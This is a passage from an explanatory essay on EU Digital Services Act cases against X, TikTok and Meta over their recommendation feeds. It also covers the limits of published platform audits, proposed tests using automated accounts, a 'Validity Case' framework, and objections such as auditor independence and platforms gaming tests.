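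In July, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the archive and data access. X must commission an external audit and carry out all its recommendations. But The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the EU's Board for Digital Services, which the Commission had consulted, judged the audit measures insufficient.

The case against TikTok deals most directly with ranking. On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission accused the company of failing to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. Part of the complaint is that the engine gives viewing time, a proxy for what users want, more weight than their explicit requests to see less of something, according to Society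 for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. In February, the Commission had also asked TikTok to adapt the engine in a case about addictive design.

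Meta faces a similar accusation about Facebook and Instagram. Duffy (2026) reports in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* that in July the Commission objected to the combination of autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and personalised recommendations. Meta disagrees and points to the time limits and parental controls in its accounts for teenagers. The Commission had already said that users can easily dismiss the time reminders and that parents need time and skill to use the controls.

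These findings are preliminary, so the companies can still answer them. If the European Commission confirms them, it can fine the companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November, shows no fine on TikTok or Meta under the Act.

### What the published audits tested

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. The table covers the duty to let users change how the engine makes recommendations.

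| Platform | What the auditors reported doing | What they did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | How large the effect was |
| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | How much it changed what users saw |
| TikTok | Sought evidence that changing the settings altered recommendations throughout the period | Whether it did, because they could not assess all the changes to the engine |

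TikTok's auditors admitted this limit and reached a negative conclusion on that point, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones despite similar difficulties. The verdicts may therefore have depended more on the auditors' candour than on the engines' behaviour. The audits also treated minors differently. YouTube's auditors said the platform distinguished children from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure, and Meta's auditors accepted whatever age a user had stated. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and later audits may be more thorough.

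The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These work well for an accounting control, which stays the same until somebody changes it, but an engine that keeps learning may behave differently a week later. Auditors also can't rely on a platform's own explanations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which certain accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos".

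Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with automated accounts that imitate users. In their example, one set of accounts has stated ages of 14 to 17 and another has stated ages of 18 to 25. Each account spends up to an hour a day on the platform for 20 days, and the auditors count the ads that match its interests. If the younger accounts do not receive significantly fewer of these ads than the older ones, the auditors conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

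This conclusion doesn't follow, because a test with few accounts may miss even a large difference. A platform that had stopped profiling minors could fail only because the audit was small. A better audit would compare the younger accounts with others of the same age that had shown no interests, and would use enough accounts to detect a difference worth acting on. The general approach is still valuable, because it tests what the engine does on the live platform without relying on the company's description.

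### Evidence for the claim behind a score

A platform can disclose its parameters and pass an audit but still draw conclusions its data don't support. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to examine directly how platforms get from data to conclusions, and they distinguish three kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What the evidence must support | How it could fail on the news site |
|---|---|---|
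| Construct | The output measures what people take it to measure | Readers call a suggestion worthwhile because it was funny, not because it informed them |
| Internal | The claimed relationship holds in the setting studied | The engine had better articles to choose from than the editors did |
| External | The finding applies where the institution will use it | Readers in another country want different things |

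More data of the same kind may not help. The number of recorded cases of a disease, for example, depends on how many people are infected and what share of infections doctors detect. Two models can fit the same counts but imply different things about the epidemic and how to respond to it. Long viewing times raise the same problem if they can come from either enjoyment or compulsion.

Randomised trials also establish less than people sometimes claim. A trial showing that AI summaries save doctors time does not show that the summaries preserve the meaning of a patient's notes. If doctors corrected the AI's mistakes during the trial, the result is evidence for doctors and the AI working together, not for the AI working alone. Mukundan and colleagues also describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 improved their work during practice, but once it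 was withdrawn they did worse than students who had never had it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm.

The proposed remedy is a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that an institution uses to justify a decision. It names who must answer a challenge, which changes require fresh validation and who can suspend the system. If the evidence supports only a limited use, the assessor permits only that use, with monitoring. If later evidence contradicts the claim, the institution suspends the system and reconsiders past decisions. The proposal sets no universal accuracy threshold, because the evidence required depends on how serious and reversible the errors are.

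The proposal fits the ladder of authority well, since each rung depends on a different claim about what an engine can do unaided. But it is meant for services that affect people's rights or life chances, such as hiring and health care, and would be excessive for a list of recommended novels. It is based partly on a 2017 Indian Supreme Court ruling on privacy, which it extends from the collection of data to the conclusions institutions draw from that data. The proposal is also untested, and it comes with the caveat that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

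### Objections to testing and audits

All this checking takes time. An editor who approves 200 suggestions a day at a minute each spends 200 minutes, and the scorer needs 100 minutes to mark the daily sample. Checking therefore takes at least half of the time that promotion could save. If the remaining benefit is too small, the site can leave the engine in its current role. This is less satisfactory for small publishers, which may never collect 3,000 scored drafts. A supplier could pool evidence from all its customers, and Mukundan and colleagues accept this if each customer still shows that the evidence applies to its own case.

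Companies also worry about trade secrets. Holdouts, random samples and complaints require no access to code, so this objection applies mainly to inspecting the model, which an auditor can do under a confidentiality agreement. A greater danger is that the findings are kept secret too. After the US House of Representatives released the Commission's decision on X, the research group EU DisinfoLab asked the Commission why it had not published the decision itself. According to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026), the Commission cited companies' commercial interests and the risk that they would stop cooperating. An audit report could withhold code and still disclose the method, the number of cases and the results.

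A company that knows how it will be tested can prepare for the test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. A scorer who samples published output at random can announce her criteria without revealing which cases she will check. Tests that use automated accounts are easier to game, because a platform might recognise the accounts and show them a tamer feed. Auditors can check for this by comparing the results with data from volunteers' real accounts.

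The hardest objection to answer is that platforms choose and pay their own auditors, who may want to be hired again. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to detailed standards, so a court can tell when they have failed. Audits of recommendation engines have no comparable standards yet. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that without concrete methods, such audits may amount to "audit-washing". Solarova and colleagues mention several alternatives, including rotating auditors and publicly funding independent ones.

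Some evidence from another field suggests that such changes could work. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Ordinarily each factory chose and paid its auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limits, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that the source of the fee mattered most. The recheckers could also return to the same chimney, but a recommendation feed may have changed since its audit, which makes it harder to recheck.
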